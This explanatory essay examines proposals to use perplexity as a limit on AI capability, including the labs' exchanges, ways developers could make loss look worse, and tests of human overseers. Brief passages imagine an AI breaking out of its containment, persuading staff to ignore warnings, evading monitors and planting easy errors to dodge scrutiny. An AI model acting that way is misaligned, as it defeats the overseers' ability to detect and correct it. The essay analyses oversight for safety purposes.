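One number can show that a new model is generally stronger than the last, but not whether people can still oversee it. The question became practical on 30 November 2026, when Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. In their OpenAI post, *People must remain in control of the future*, they back perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, as a shared measure. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they call it OpenAI's "closest approximation of model IQ".

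Under the proposal, a lab could pass each limit only after showing that it had enough safeguards, and the limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve. The first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. The post doesn't say where that limit should be or who would check that labs obey it.

Altman and Brockman argue that even if developers build AI perfectly aligned with human intentions, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). Control doesn't always require understanding, since a small program can confirm proofs that hardly anyone understands. But that program checks only the finished proofs, not what the system that wrote them does next.

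### What perplexity measures

A language model reads text in pieces called tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives every possible next token a probability. Suppose it gives the three tokens that actually come next probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their geometric mean is 1/4. Perplexity is 1 divided by that mean, so here it is 4, the same as if the model had given four tokens equal probability at each step. A model that gave all three a probability of 1/2 would have predicted the text better and have a lower perplexity, 2. Researchers usually report the natural logarithm of perplexity, called log-perplexity or loss, which is 1.39 for the first model and 0.69 for the second.

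Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, made the case for this measure in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, a week before the Altman and Brockman post. He argues that the many techniques in modern AI mostly harness the intelligence that comes from one simple process: pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict a very large amount of text. Predicting text well takes more than grammar. To predict the result at the end of a calculation, a model has to do the arithmetic, and to predict the next line of a program, it helps to know what the program is for. Any ability that helps to predict some kind of text can therefore lower perplexity.

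Some evidence also suggests that prediction and benchmark scores improve together. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) found that when models train on a fixed amount of text per parameter, their accuracy on several popular benchmarks follows a simple curve as the training budget grows. Loss follows such curves too, so among models trained in the same way, the better predictor should usually do better on benchmarks.

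Even so, one training process can produce many separate abilities, and perplexity is an average weighted by what the test text contains. Suppose one token in 10,000 depends on some rare ability, and a new model raises its probability for those tokens from 1 to 99 percent. That change alone lowers its log-perplexity by less than 0.0005. OpenAI's published scores for 13 models come from text in its own codebase, so they mostly reflect how well the models predict that material.

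Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that those log-perplexity scores fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, then suddenly began falling by about 0.156 a year. According to Pachocki's figures, listed in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. He expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70. At the recent pace, a developer would get from 0.76 to that range in about five to six months.

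Which capabilities appear at which score is clear only in hindsight. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) quotes Yudkowsky's remark that nobody on Earth had predicted this. Some text is unpredictable even for a perfect model, so the lowest possible loss is above zero, but nobody knows its value. A drop from 0.76 to 0.70 removes 38 percent of the remaining avoidable loss if the minimum is 0.60, but only 13 percent if it is 0.30.

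Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines benchmark scores, does not show the sharp acceleration that perplexity shows this year. METR researchers hypothesize that the measures differ because some models gain more than others from writing longer outputs, which perplexity does not measure. Whether an overseer who followed a single number saw the acceleration would therefore depend on which number they followed.

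### Equal loss, unequal capability

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to Pachocki on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks to basing a limit on it. The most important is that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which models learn, among other things, to write code and solve science problems.

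*Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) compares OpenAI's published losses with scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.902–0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.902–0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902–0.904 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and let o3 through, although o3 was the more capable model. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also differed in capability despite having nearly the same loss, with index scores of 130, 133 and 140. Kaplan concludes that a model's loss indicates roughly the least it can do, but not the most. Overseers need to know the most a system can do to tell whether it is beyond them.

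These exceptions are large. According to Don't Worry About the Vase, OpenAI's pretraining scores hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so nearly all of the company's progress came from later training and from reasoning. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, had already warned that laws based on the scale of pretraining would face this problem if developers turned to other methods.

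Pachocki acknowledges that advances outside pretraining are among the challenges for his proposal to base limits on "perplexity and other measurements", as Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) note in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. The labs agree that perplexity is not enough and disagree mainly about how much weight to give it.

### What developers would do under a limit

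Developers normally want a high benchmark score, but under a limit on perplexity they would want their models to look like bad predictors, which is easy to arrange. Larsen and colleagues point out that a model could be extremely capable without using the letter Z. Suppose one token in 100 contains a Z, and a developer trains a model to give every such token a probability of one in a million. A model with a log-perplexity of 0.76 would then score about 0.89, close to GPT-4, and could still do nearly everything it did before.

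An inspector would notice such a crude trick, but others would be harder to spot. 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, reports Kaplan's view that developers could, at almost no cost, train a model differently so that its loss looks worse but the model is just as strong.

Even honest scores are hard to compare between companies. If another model treated the first two tokens in the earlier example as one, it could give that longer token and the last token a probability of 1/8 each. Its perplexity would be 8 instead of 4, although both models give the whole passage the same probability, 1/64. Measuring loss per character would solve this problem, but each lab also uses its own test data. Kaplan says that only the shapes of the two companies' curves can be compared, not their heights.

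His third objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies to do more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to make models behave in unintended ways. Anthropic uses thousands of training environments for reinforcement learning, and the Chinese article reports that the company has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. If he is right, a limit could keep the measured number down while making systems harder to oversee. Nobody has tried such a limit, so the size of this effect is unknown.

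Limiting perplexity still has an advantage over the more familiar approach of limiting computing power. A METR employee quoted by Don't Worry About the Vase notes that much recent progress seems to come from using computing power more efficiently. Anthropic has disclosed that it trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, far less than outsiders had assumed. A limit on computing power would miss these gains, while a perplexity limit would account for any that improved pretraining. Larsen and colleagues therefore consider a perplexity limit good but worse than other ways to slow development, and would accept it as part of a larger set of rules.

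### Four systems and one overseer

A better test of general capability would fix some of these problems, but combining several abilities into one number would still lose information. Suppose an overseer is average on four abilities. The table shows how many human standard deviations each of four systems is above or below that level.

| System | Mathematics | Reading pictures | Computer intrusion | Persuasion | Average | Unevenness |
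|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 2 | -1 | -1 | 1 | 2.12 |
| B | -1 | -1 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 2.12 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| D | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

A, B and C have the same average, but they pose very different problems. The overseer can use a program to check A's formal proofs, and A is worse than the overseer at breaking into computers and persuading people. B is weak at mathematics, but it may be able to break into the computers meant to contain it and persuade someone to ignore the warning signs. C has no weakness to exploit, but about one person in six is at least as good as C at any one ability, so a company could hire people who match it on each ability.

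The last column is the jaggedness index of Morris and colleagues, which measures how much a system's lead over people varies. It separates A from C, but it is the same for A and B, and it is zero for both C and D. Yet only about one person in 32,000 could match D at any one of the four, so hiring better reviewers would not solve the problem. A low index is therefore no reason for an overseer to feel reassured, because a system that leaves people no advantage at all can have an index of zero.

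### Separate thresholds for dangerous abilities

Companies' safety frameworks already set thresholds for particular abilities, such as helping make biological weapons, breaking into computers and automating AI research. When a model reaches one, the company is supposed to add safeguards or hold the model back. A threshold of 3 for intrusion would flag B and D and clear A and C, which no average could do.

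This approach misses abilities that nobody put on the list. A framework without persuasion, for example, would miss AI's lead over champion debaters. It can also miss combinations of abilities. If the thresholds for intrusion and persuasion were both 3, a system at 2.5 on each would pass, although it might talk an employee into revealing a password and then carry out the rest of the attack itself. Thresholds also leave out how capable the overseers are. The same level of hacking skill might be manageable for a company with a good security team and disastrous for one without.

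Thresholds on dangerous abilities are also a poor guide to whether people can check a system's ordinary work. System A would pass, but if it did research that nobody could formally verify, its mistakes could go unnoticed.

### A floor and its peaks

Another possibility is to report both a system's floor, the level it reaches on nearly every ability, and its highest peaks. The floor indicates which jobs the system could do without human help, because a job often fails at its weakest step. The peaks show where the system might overpower an overseer. Perplexity could help estimate the floor, since loss gives a rough lower bound on capability.

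Reporting the floor and peak separates C, where both are 1, from D, where both are 4, which the jaggedness index could not do. But A and B both have a floor of -1 and a peak of 4, so the report would have to name the peaks as well as give their height. It would also miss any peak that nobody had tested, and new peaks are the ones overseers most need to know about. Adding one obscure test on which a system does badly can lower the floor without making the system any safer, so the floor should be a level the system reaches on nearly every ability rather than its single worst score.

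### Testing the overseer

All these measures describe the AI system, so someone still has to work out what its score means for oversight. A more direct method is to plant known errors in work from a particular domain and count how many a particular overseer catches. The overseer would use their usual tools, including proof checkers and other AI models, so the test would measure the overseer and tools together.

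Suppose reviewers catch 45 of 50 errors planted in AI-written programs. Their true detection rate is probably between 78 and 97 percent. Suppose they also find 18 errors that nobody planted. If they catch unplanted errors at the same 90 percent rate, the programs contained about 20 of them, and about two remain. But if the AI's own errors are subtler and the reviewers catch only half of them, about 18 remain. The test must also include correct programs, because a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every planted error.

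The method is therefore only as good as the planted errors. People tend to plant mistakes they can imagine, but an AI system may make others. The system could write the errors itself, as in the backdoor game that Engels and colleagues used, but a system trying to avoid later scrutiny could plant easy ones. Results from program code are also weak evidence about biology, and results for one model may not hold for the next. Catching an error also doesn't help if the overseer can't stop the system from acting on it.

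Some of the labs' own proposals include measures other than general capability. Kaplan wants a general capability score, direct tests of whether models can evade the monitors watching them, and a measure of how much AI speeds up AI research. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic includes a measure of how well it can oversee and intervene in what AI agents do on its systems, and promises outside evaluators access to check it. Lorica (2026) argues in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that progress in monitoring deserves at least as much attention as the usual measures of model performance.

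Perplexity is much easier to measure than any of this, and developers get it before the later stages of training, so an unexpected drop could be a reason to start direct tests early. Overseers would still have little time. Landymore (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. That is long enough to run many tests, but not to build one like Zero Energy, the AI Security Institute's simulated network, which took five months. Overseers would have to prepare most of their tests before the model existed, when they could only guess what it would be best at.
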